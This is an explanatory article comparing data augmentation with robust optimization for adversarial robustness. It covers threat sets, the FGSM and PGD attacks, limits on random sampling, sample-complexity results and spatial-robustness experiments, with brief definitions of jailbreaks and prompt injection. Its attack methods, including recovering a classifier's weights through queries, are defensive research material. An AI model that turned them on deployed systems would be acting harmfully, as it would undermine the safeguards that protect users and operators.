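# Data augmentation versus robust optimization: why training on known attacks does not give general robustness

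## What is the difference between sampling attacks and searching for the worst one?

Data augmentation and robust optimization both train a machine-learning model to cope with altered inputs. In data augmentation, developers train on altered copies of their data, such as rotated photographs, noisy recordings, or prompts from a list of known attacks. They choose the alterations at random or from a fixed list, without regard to the current model. In robust optimization, they search for the permitted alteration that makes the current model do worst and train on that. Researchers worked out much of the theory on image classifiers, starting in 2013. The same questions now come up for language models, whose users sometimes try to get answers that the developers trained the model to refuse.

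Both methods give the model altered inputs, but the difference between them matters when someone wants the model to fail. An attacker needs only one alteration that works, and will search for it rather than pick one at random.

### The loss, the threat set and the attacker

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers written as $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the training data.

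A model can have a low average loss and still misclassify inputs very close to ones it gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimization to search for the smallest change to each image that would make a network misclassify it. They found such a change for every sample on every network they studied, usually one that was hard to see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. When they instead added random noise to handwritten digits, so heavy that a person could hardly read them, 51% were still classified correctly. The changes found by the search were roughly a sixteenth of that size, but none of the digits altered this way were classified correctly.

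To say what a defence should withstand, one has to say what the attacker may do. The threat set $S$ contains all the changes to an input that the defender assumes an attacker can make. For images the usual choice is the $\ell_\infty$ ball (read "L-infinity"),

$$S = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\},$$

which lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon = 8$ on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Even if each can only move in whole steps, from −8 to +8, the threat set around one image holds $17^{3072}$ perturbations, a number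 with 3,780 digits. Nobody can go through them all, so a defender has to sample from $S$ or search it.

The $\ell_\infty$ ball is used more for convenience than because it describes real attackers. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that it matches human perception poorly. Shifting a whole picture up by one pixel is unnoticeable to a person but falls outside the ball, because pixel values jump at the edges of objects. Noise on a smooth surface can be visible and still stay inside the ball. The worst-case objective does not require a ball, and Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, states it for numerical perturbation sets of any form.

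With text, the attacker adds words, deletes them or rewrites the passage instead of making small numerical shifts, and $\delta$ stands for the edit. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Mucsányi and colleagues take the threat set for jailbreaks to be all possible prompts. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows that person's instructions instead of the user's.

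An adaptive attacker designs or optimises the attack against the particular defended model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines such an attacker as one who acts after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of it, and has to respect only the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about what attackers can do and know. In a static evaluation, the tester fixes the attacks in advance and runs them without regard to the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls defending against such non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". One reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes an attack fail by making gradients (the slopes that many attacks follow) useless to it, without reducing the number of harmful perturbations.

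Testers usually report either attack success rate or robust accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker gets the result sought. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried on each input. If attack A fools a model on one half of the images and attack B fools it on the other half, each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image leaves 0%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting this per-input figure. Trying more attacks can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy against the whole threat set on those test inputs.

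### Three training objectives

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that developers collect or compute before training and do not update as the model changes. Write $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$ for its members, which may differ from input to input, and write $r$ for a probability distribution over $S$. The three objectives are then:

Fixed attack set:
$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\tfrac{1}{k}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y)\Big]$$

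Random draws from the threat set:
$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Robust optimization:
$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the data and, when perturbations are drawn at random, over the perturbations too. Robust optimization still averages over inputs and takes the worst case only over what an attacker can do to each one.

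An average loss can't exceed the maximum, so if the listed attacks lie in $S$, a low robust loss guarantees a low average loss on both listed and random perturbations. The reverse doesn't hold. With cross-entropy, a misclassified input has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69, because the classifier gives the right class a probability of at most half. If the robust loss is 0.07, at most about a tenth of inputs can have a successful attack in $S$. If the average loss over random draws is 0.07, at most about a tenth of the draws cause an error, but every input may still have a successful attack in $S$. Mądry and colleagues base their case for the worst-case objective on this kind of guarantee, which covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay inside $S$.

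Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimization later became its own field, with uses in engineering, logistics and finance. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) explains that in robust optimization, a planner who does not know a problem's data exactly defines an "uncertainty set" of values the data might take, then picks the solution that does best under the worst of them. Some familiar statistical methods are forms of robust optimization. For example, fitting a linear model against the worst error of bounded size in the data matrix is equivalent to fitting it to the recorded data with a penalty on large coefficients. Shaham and colleagues derive the training of neural networks on adversarial examples from the same principle, using a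 small neighbourhood of each training point as its uncertainty set.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues later proved, in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021), that under technical conditions the robust objective equals an average over perturbations drawn from a distribution that an opponent chooses to make the loss as large as possible. In one form, the opponent's best distribution gives no weight to perturbations whose loss is below a cutoff and weights the others in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. Because the losses depend on $\theta$, the distribution has to change as $\theta$ changes. If the defender holds it fixed, the objective becomes random data augmentation. On this account, a defender could train robustly by sampling, without ever finding the single worst perturbation, as long as the sampling followed the weaknesses of the current model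 instead of using a distribution chosen in advance.

### How the search works: FGSM and PGD

Adversarial training is robust optimization in practice. At each step, the developer takes a batch of examples, holds $\theta$ fixed, and runs an inner search for the perturbation of each example that gives the highest loss. The developer then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the loss on them. Danskin's theorem justifies this update under conditions that neural networks meet only approximately. The developer then repeats the search against the updated model.

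The cheapest inner search in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Shaham and colleagues derive this step from a linear approximation of the loss near $x$, $L(\theta,x,y) + \langle \nabla_x L, \delta\rangle$. Each value contributes its own slope times its own shift, so the approximation is largest within the $\ell_\infty$ ball when every value moves to its limit in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression this solution is exact, as Goodfellow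 and colleagues note. For a deep network it is an estimate, but often accurate enough to cause many errors. Mądry and colleagues saw the accuracy of an MNIST network with ordinary training fall from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one big step with many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

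Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside the threat set to the nearest point inside it. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, three uphill steps take it to 0.53, and a fourth to 0.54 gets clipped back to 0.53. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. PGD recomputes the gradient at each $x^t$, so a pixel's direction of change can reverse when the sign of its gradient does.

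A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Let $\delta$ range from −1 to 1, and suppose the loss rises from $\delta = 0$ to a peak at 0.4, then falls below its starting value by $\delta = 1$. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is lower than on the original input. PGD with steps of 0.1 climbs to the peak and stays near it. But if there is a higher peak at −0.8, PGD starting from zero misses it because the slope leads toward 0.4. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues start the search at a random point in the threat set, and attackers often restart it several times. Even then, PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum.

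A better search takes more computation. Shaham and colleagues expected training with a single search step to take about twice as long as ordinary training, because each update needs one pass through the network to find the perturbation and another to adjust the parameters. Mądry and colleagues used 7 search steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so by the same count their training took about 8 and 41 times as much computation as ordinary training.

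### Four ways of choosing the training attacks

| Method | Is the attack recomputed against the current model? | How hard does it maximise the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list | No | Not at all during training, though the attacks may have been strong against some earlier model |
| Random draw | No; the draws are new each time but ignore the model | Not at all |
| Weak search (FGSM) | Yes | One step, on a straight-line estimate of the loss |
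| Strong search (PGD with many steps and random starts) | Yes | Many steps, usually close to a local maximum |

FGSM training falls between data augmentation and robust optimization. Unlike augmentation, it computes its attacks from the current model, but it searches for them with only one gradient step. How much this weakens the defense depends on $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues observe that for small $\varepsilon$ the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same perturbations. For large $\varepsilon$ the perturbations differ, and a network can learn to withstand the one-step attack while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who takes several steps.

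Training runs that use the same attack can belong in different rows. Developers who run PGD once against last year's model, save the results and train a new model on them are using a fixed list, however thorough the original search was. Some training runs fall between the rows. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, kept a pool of adversarial examples during training and continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, so at any moment some of the attacks were current and others were out of date.

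Authors use "data augmentation" and "adversarial training" inconsistently. Goodfellow and colleagues "continually" updated their adversarial examples to match the current model, which is adversarial training in the sense used here, but they call it a "form of data augmentation". Mądry and colleagues likewise write of a dataset "augmented" with FGSM examples. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, reserve "data augmentation" for random draws from a known distribution. Other authors apply "adversarial training" to any training on attacks, including training on a fixed list of jailbreaks. The threat set is also called the "perturbation set", "uncertainty set" or "strategy space". To tell which method a defence uses, readers therefore have to check when the developers computed the attacks and against which model.

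### A threat set of 1,000 perturbations

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) distinguishes an adversary who searches the whole threat set exhaustively from a "lazy" one who draws from a probability measure over it. Suppose the threat set for one input contains 1,000 perturbations and the model errs on 3 of them. An exhaustive adversary always succeeds, while a lazy adversary who makes one uniform draw succeeds 0.3% of the time. The lazy adversary has an even chance of at least one success with 231 independent draws, and about a 95% chance with 1,000. An attacker who can make unlimited attempts with little effort can therefore rely on sampling when the set is this small.

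Now let the defender pick 100 of the 1,000 at random, once, as a fixed attack set. The set misses all three failures if each of them falls among the 900 left out, which has probability

$$\frac{900}{1000}\cdot\frac{899}{999}\cdot\frac{898}{998} \approx 0.73.$$

So about 73% of the time the defender sees a perfect score on the list, although the exhaustive attacker still wins every time. The list contains all three failures about one time in a thousand. In the remaining cases, training may repair one or two of them, but a full search succeeds as often as before because it needs only one. Each update to the model can also create new failures among the 900 attacks not on the list, and the list is no more likely to catch those. This arithmetic assumes that what the model learns from the 100 listed attacks does not carry over to the rest. In real models some of it does, and experiments are needed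 to measure how much.

Training on fresh random draws eventually covers the perturbations that a fixed list misses, including all three that cause failures in a set of 1,000. But those three have little effect on the average loss. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.01 on 997 perturbations and 5 on the other three, while model B has a loss of 0.05 on all 1,000. Model A's average is about 0.025, half of model B's, so minimizing the average loss selects A. Minimizing the worst-case loss selects B, because A's highest loss is 5 and B's is only 0.05, which means B gives the right answer a probability of about 95% under every perturbation.

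Robey and colleagues (2022) propose an intermediate criterion, which counts an input as a failure only if the share of perturbations that cause an error exceeds a tolerance $\rho$. The model that errs on 3 of the 1,000 perturbations passes on this input if $\rho$ is 1% and fails if it is 0.1%. A tolerance of 1% may be reasonable if the perturbations come from rain or a worn sensor, because nobody is choosing among them and the model will be wrong about three times in a thousand. But an attacker who can search will use one of the three perturbations that cause an error every time.

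## Why does a good average say so little about the worst case?

In a threat set of 1,000 perturbations, an attacker can find a failure by trying enough of them at random. In the far larger threat sets around images, failures can be too rare to find by random sampling, but an attacker who knows the model can compute one in a single step. A linear classifier is simple enough that we can show this by hand.

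### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

A linear classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. The sign of the total, the score $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$, decides between two classes. Suppose an image belongs to the positive class and has a positive score. An attacker who can change each value by up to $\varepsilon$ wants to push the score below zero. The FGSM step, which is exact for a linear score, lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, all by the full $\varepsilon$:

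$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; -\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| \;=\; -\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

Random noise does much less. If each $\delta_i$ is an independent uniform draw between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, it has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2/3$. Variances of independent terms add up, so the shift in the score has mean zero and standard deviation

$$\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt3},\qquad \|w\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

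A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a linear score gives each value a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, the worst perturbation of up to $\varepsilon$ per value shifts the score by $3{,}072\,\varepsilon$. Random noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ shifts it with a standard deviation of only $32\,\varepsilon$, because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes all move the score in the same direction.

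Now suppose the score is $320\,\varepsilon$ above zero, a margin of ten standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of bounded independent terms strays far from its mean, gives

$$\Pr\big[w\cdot\delta\le-320\,\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,(320\,\varepsilon)^2}{3072\,(2\varepsilon)^2}\right)\approx 6\times10^{-8}.$$

That is less than one in ten million, and the normal approximation puts the true probability nearer $10^{-23}$. A tester who ran a million random draws on this image would almost certainly see no error. The attacker needs $320/3072$ of the budget, or about a tenth. With $\varepsilon=8$ on the 0-to-255 scale, moving every colour value by one level in the right direction is enough.

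As a vector, the noise is about $32\,\varepsilon$ long, while the shortest successful attack is only $320\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{3072}\approx5.8\,\varepsilon$ long. The noise still fails because it points in a random direction, and in 3,072 dimensions a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the direction of that attack.

An attacker's advantage over random noise depends on how evenly the weights are spread. The worst shift is $\sqrt3\,\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ times the standard deviation of the shift that noise causes. If a single pixel value decides the class, this ratio is 1.7 and noise tests the classifier reasonably well. At a margin of $0.5\,\varepsilon$, a quarter of all draws flip the label. If $n$ values matter equally, the ratio is $\sqrt{3n}$, or 96 for CIFAR-10 and 672 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) cites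 earlier proofs of similar scaling for certain families of classifiers. If their robustness to random noise stays fixed, the perturbation needed to fool them shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the dimension.

Training on random noise pushes the weights down, but far more weakly than training on the worst case would. Suppose a developer fits the score to a target $y$ by minimising the squared error $(y-w\cdot x)^2$. Averaging over uniform noise adds exactly $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2/3$ to the loss, whereas the worst case turns the loss into $(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)^2$. If the model fits the input perfectly, the noise adds $1{,}024\,\varepsilon^2$ to the loss and the worst case adds about $9.4$ million $\varepsilon^2$.

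Deep networks are not linear, but part of the argument carries over wherever the boundary between two classes is roughly flat. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered an input at distance $a$ from a flat boundary and a perturbation drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $b\ge a$. They proved that the perturbation crosses the boundary with probability at most

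$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{a^2}{b^2}\Big)^{n/2}.$$

With $n=3{,}072$ and noise of up to five times the length of the smallest attack, this is about $3\times10^{-28}$. Random noise fooled real networks more often than that. Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 draws of that size on each attackable CIFAR-10 test image, and at least one draw flipped the label on 2.6% of the images. At ten times the length, the figure was 41%, whereas a flat boundary would give only about one image in 5,000. Either the boundaries curve, or the search for the smallest attacks missed some shorter ones.

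Sutton and colleagues also found a case where random noise does expose the problem. If typical inputs lie right at the decision boundary, random perturbations change the classification of a steady share of them, regardless of the number of dimensions. But a classifier that sensitive would be useless in practice. When typical inputs are farther from the boundary, random perturbations rarely cause errors, so the classifier looks stable even if an attacker can still push inputs across.

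### How many random points does it take to force a margin?

In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) worked out how much added data a linear classifier needs to guarantee a margin, defined as the distance from its boundary to the nearest original training point. The original data has $d$ dimensions and can be separated by a plane, and $\gamma^*$ is the widest margin any plane achieves. The developer adds $N$ altered copies of the training points, and the training algorithm may return any plane that puts every original and added point on its correct side. The guaranteed margin is the smallest margin among those planes.

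With fewer than $d+1$ added points, where $d$ is the input dimension, the guaranteed margin is zero (Theorem 1), because one can tilt or shift the separating plane until it touches an original training point and still fit all the data. For CIFAR-10 images, any guarantee therefore requires at least 3,073 added points. Exactly $d+1$ can be enough to force the best margin. If $d$ of them lie on the best plane with one label, and one more lies among them with the other label, no other plane fits. But to place them, the developer must already know the best plane. A developer who can only make bounded changes to existing data may, for some data sets, have to alter every point in a class to get any margin.

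For random augmentation, each added point is an original plus a random vector of length $r$. Theorem 4 then limits the guarantee. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{guaranteed margin}\;\le\; r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N+2\ln(1/\eta)}{d}}.$$

The proof moves the widest-margin plane toward one class until it is a small distance $a$ from the nearest original point. The plane still fits the original data, and it also fits the added data unless one of the random vectors extends more than $a$ in the direction perpendicular to the plane. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector typically extends about 1.8% of its length in any given direction, so it takes an enormous number of draws to get one that extends much farther.

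With $d=3{,}072$, a million added points and $\eta=0.01$, the numerator is $27.6+9.2=36.8$, so the guaranteed margin is at most about 11% of $r$. A billion points raise the limit to 13%. Guaranteeing a margin of $r/2$ would take roughly $10^{165}$ points ($\ln N \approx 379$).

Since the limit grows in proportion to $r$, a developer can get a wider margin by using larger noise, until the two classes overlap. Rajput and colleagues show (Theorem 5) that for a data set of two points, adding $16d$ or more copies of one point, with noise of length about $15\sqrt d\,\gamma^*$ or more, almost always prevents any plane from separating the classes. Theorem 6 gives a safe range for smaller noise. With a million added points, noise of length up to about $10\,\gamma^*$ has at most a one-in-a-million chance of making the data inseparable.

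Rajput and colleagues prove that within the safe range, about $d^2$ copies of each original point are enough to guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible margin. For $d=3{,}072$ that is 9.4 million copies per point, and with noise just under $10\,\gamma^*$ their formula gives a margin of about 18% of $\gamma^*$. With noise of length $\gamma^*$, the same guarantee would take at least $7\times10^{18}$ points. So developers need exponentially many points if they draw noise of about the size they want to withstand. They can avoid this by training on much larger noise, if the data stays usable. Linear data does, because most of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. This is less clear for photographs. Sutton and colleagues found that large training noise greatly reduced the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks and did little to stop attacks.

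The theorem concerns only the worst plane that fits the data, and training may well choose a better one. A support vector machine, which maximizes the margin directly, finds a plane with margin $\gamma^*$ without any added points. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that such a plane is easy to find and that no equally reliable method is known for neural networks. They extend their analysis to some nonlinear classifiers, including nearest-neighbour ones, and find a data set for which the guaranteed margin again grows only with the square root of $\ln N$. Their results show that fitting the noisy copies, even perfectly, guarantees very little margin by itself. They do not imply that a model trained on noise will be fragile, because the training algorithm or the form of the model may provide more.

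### What random sampling does guarantee

Engineers have long used sampling in robust optimization too. They may need a design that satisfies some requirement for every value of an uncertain quantity, such as the load on a bridge. Each value adds a constraint, so there are infinitely many. In the scenario approach, engineers draw $N$ of these constraints at random and find the best design that satisfies all $N$. Practitioners used this as a rule of thumb for decades. In 2005, Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi gave it a systematic theory, which shows what such a sample can guarantee.

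The theory is strongest for convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Let $k$ be the number of quantities the engineer can adjust, and $V$ the probability that the finished design violates a new constraint, drawn in the same way as the others. Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that

$$\Pr[V>v]\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}v^i(1-v)^{N-i},$$

so that $V$ is at most $k/(N+1)$ on average. The bound holds for any distribution of constraints, and for a whole class of problems it is exact.

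Choosing a linear classifier is a problem of this kind if each constraint requires the classifier to get one randomly altered image right by a set amount, and the developer picks the smallest weights that satisfy all the constraints, assuming some weights do. A classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,073 adjustable numbers, counting the weights and a constant. With a million sampled constraints, the chance of violating a new one is at most 0.31% on average, and with 99% confidence it is below about 0.32%, regardless of the size of the threat set.

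A million random points thus give a useful bound here, though in Rajput and colleagues' theorem they could force a margin of only 11% of $r$. The two results are compatible because the scenario bound limits how much of the sampling distribution can lie beyond the boundary, while a margin requires that no point within a certain distance lies beyond it. A classifier can violate only 0.3% of new constraints and still be vulnerable to a successful attack on every image. Sutton and colleagues call such a classifier probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable.

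The scenario bound is enough if perturbations arise by chance and the developer sampled from the right distribution. It does not hold against an attacker, who chooses perturbations instead of drawing them at random, and making failures rarer does not necessarily make them harder to find. If a random perturbation succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who guesses needs about $1/p$ attempts on average, which is at least 17 million in the linear example with a margin of $320\,\varepsilon$. An attacker who can read the weights needs one calculation, and one who sees only the scores can recover every weight with 3,073 queries, one on the original image and one for each input value with only that value slightly changed. Making $p$ a thousand times smaller makes guessing take a thousand times longer, but it does not add any work for these two attackers. They can also reuse the perturbation they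 find, because it lowers the score of every image in the class by the same amount.

A low chance of success per attempt protects a system when an attacker can't use failed attempts to choose the next one. A random 128-bit password is safe because a guess with one wrong bit fails just like any other wrong guess. A classifier's score, however, usually changes gradually as the input changes, so an attacker can use its slope to decide how to change the input next.

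### How many perturbations does a learner need if it can search?

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) analyses a popular method that trains an ordinary classifier on randomly perturbed data, then labels each new input by majority vote over the classifier's predictions at nearby points. The paper shows that this method can fail to match the best classifier for the same perturbation radius, but works if some tolerance is allowed, meaning that its errors at radius $r$ are compared with the lowest achievable at a slightly larger radius, $(1+\gamma)r$.

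Even then, Ashtiani and colleagues' bound on the number of training examples contains the factor $(1+1/\gamma)^{O(D)}$, where $D$ is the doubling dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in the data. With $\gamma=1$, the factor is 2 raised to some multiple of $D$, and they conclude that the method is unusable on high-dimensional data. The bound is an upper limit, so the method might need fewer examples. They also give a more elaborate algorithm that still samples perturbations at random but whose bound grows only in proportion to $D$. Random sampling may therefore be workable in theory if the learner does more with the samples than train on them.

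Other results count how many times a learner must retrain or request an attack. Ashtiani and colleagues report that, for a threat set of $k$ perturbations, Montasser and others showed in 2020 how to build a robust classifier with on the order of $(\log k)^2$ calls to an ordinary training algorithm, and that at least on the order of $\log k$ calls are necessary. For the $17^{3072}$ perturbations around a CIFAR-10 image, the base-2 logarithm of $k$ is only about 12,600.

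A thought experiment shows how so few steps can deal with so many perturbations. Suppose a linear classifier stores its 3,073 parameters as 32-bit numbers, which allows at most $2^{98{,}336}$ settings, and suppose at least one setting withstands every perturbation. The learner starts with all the settings and classifies by majority vote among them. Whenever an attacker finds a perturbation that the vote misclassifies, the learner discards the settings that got it wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. After at most 98,336 successful attacks, no further attack can succeed. The vote already classifies nearly all random perturbations correctly, and these may eliminate hardly any settings. Such a vote would be impossible to compute in practice, but it shows why an attack on the current model can be more useful than a vast number of random draws.

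Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) turned this idea into general bounds in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*. They give the learner a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that either finds a successful perturbation of a given example or confirms that there is none. If some classifier in the class withstands every perturbation, the number of calls the learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the Littlestone dimension of the class. This dimension is the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence of examples can force on the best possible learner, and it does not depend on the size of the threat set. If the dimension is infinite, as it is for linear classifiers with unlimited precision, no finite number of calls is enough in general.

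Montasser and colleagues note that perfect oracles are generally intractable to compute, even for simple threat sets, and that PGD is not one. With an imperfect attack procedure, they can guarantee a low error only against that procedure, and only if the procedure does not learn or adapt over time. An attacker who adapts to the finished classifier may cause a much higher error.

A learner also needs enough training examples for its robustness to carry over to new inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple model of the data, robust learning can take significantly more examples than ordinary learning, whichever training algorithm the developer uses. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that the number of examples sufficient for every data distribution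 is the same for robust and ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever the threat set. These results are compatible because the hardest distributions already require many examples for ordinary learning, whereas Schmidt and colleagues chose one for which ordinary learning needs few.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner repeatedly takes about half of the training data at random and finds the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on that subset, without sampling perturbations. All these classifiers then vote. The vote matters because earlier work had shown that a single classifier chosen this way can fail on new inputs, even when the class contains a perfectly robust one. In each round, the learner must know the threat set and minimise the worst-case error exactly, whereas adversarial training of a deep network only approximates this minimisation.

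## What happens when both methods train on the same perturbations?

Theoretical bounds don't show how much robustness a real network loses by training on random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. Measuring this requires training two networks on the same kind of perturbation, one with each method, and testing them strictly enough to find most of their failures. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran et al., 2017) makes this comparison with rotated and shifted images.

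Their threat set has only three dimensions: rotation by up to 30° either way, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The largest shift is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With so few dimensions, a tester can check the threat set almost completely. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of each image. Grid accuracy is the share of images for which the network got all 775 versions right.

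### One random draw or the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues trained one network with data augmentation, applying a single random transformation to each image at each step. For another, they drew ten random transformations of each image from the same range, ran the current network on all ten, and trained only on the one with the highest loss. This "worst-of-10" training takes about six times as long, because it needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, while augmentation needs one of each.

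| Data | Training | Unaltered images | One random transformation | Grid of 775 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| | Augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| | Augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
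| | Augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training beats augmentation by 1.4 points on random transformations and by 10.3 points on the grid. On ImageNet, the gaps are 4.6 and 19.9 points. A developer who tested only with random transformations would have seen much less reason to do the extra computation that worst-of-10 training requires.

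Augmentation still accounted for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. It raised grid accuracy by 56 points, more than five times what worst-of-10 training added beyond that. On ImageNet, augmentation added only 1.5 points. Engstrom and colleagues call its benefit marginal on both datasets in their introduction, which is accurate only for ImageNet. The augmented ImageNet network also lost 10 points of accuracy on unaltered images, while the worst-of-10 network lost none. The reason is unclear, since both networks trained on the same range of transformations. If the augmented network was poorly trained, the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of worst-of-10 training. But the augmented network kept only 50% of its unaltered-image accuracy on the grid, against 69% for the worst-of-10 network, so its lower accuracy on unaltered images probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

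On MNIST, augmentation alone raised grid accuracy from 26% to almost 96%, and worst-of-10 training added only 1.5 points more. The gain was small because augmentation had left few errors to remove. Worst-of-10 training removed 36% of the errors that augmentation left on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet, so choosing perturbations by loss worked about as well on MNIST as on the other two datasets.

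### What choosing by loss adds

Both networks draw from the same distribution, and both update on one transformed copy of each image per step. The design therefore isolates the choice by loss fairly well. To see how much this choice changes the training data, suppose that 1% of an image's transformations cause errors and that these have the highest losses. Augmentation then trains on a failure 1% of the time, and worst-of-10 training does so with probability

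$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}\approx 9.6\%.$$

Worst-of-10 is still a coarse search, because ten random picks from the 775 grid points would include the worst one only about 1.3% of the time.

The other difference between the two networks is computation, since robust optimization took six times as long to train. The comparison didn't include a network that used that much time to train on more random draws, so longer training with augmentation might close some of the gap.

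Engstrom and colleagues also trained on a wider range of perturbations than the test covers, with rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to 13%. On CIFAR-10, this raised grid accuracy to 61.69% for augmentation and 71.15% for worst-of-10. They also tested voting, in which a trained network classifies several random transformations of each input and returns the most common answer. With voting, the CIFAR-10 network augmented over the wider range reached 76.54%, more than worst-of-10 training without voting. Worst-of-10 training with voting reached 81.52%. On ImageNet, voting raised the best augmented network to only 46.98%, still below worst-of-10 training alone.

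Small details of the transformation also mattered. Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues normally filled with black. A CIFAR-10 network that they augmented this way scored 59.87% on a grid with black corners and 40.55% when they filled the corners by mirroring the image. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 56.95% and 52.60%, respectively. Defining the threat set as "rotations up to 30°" omits the corner filling, which can change the score by 19 points.

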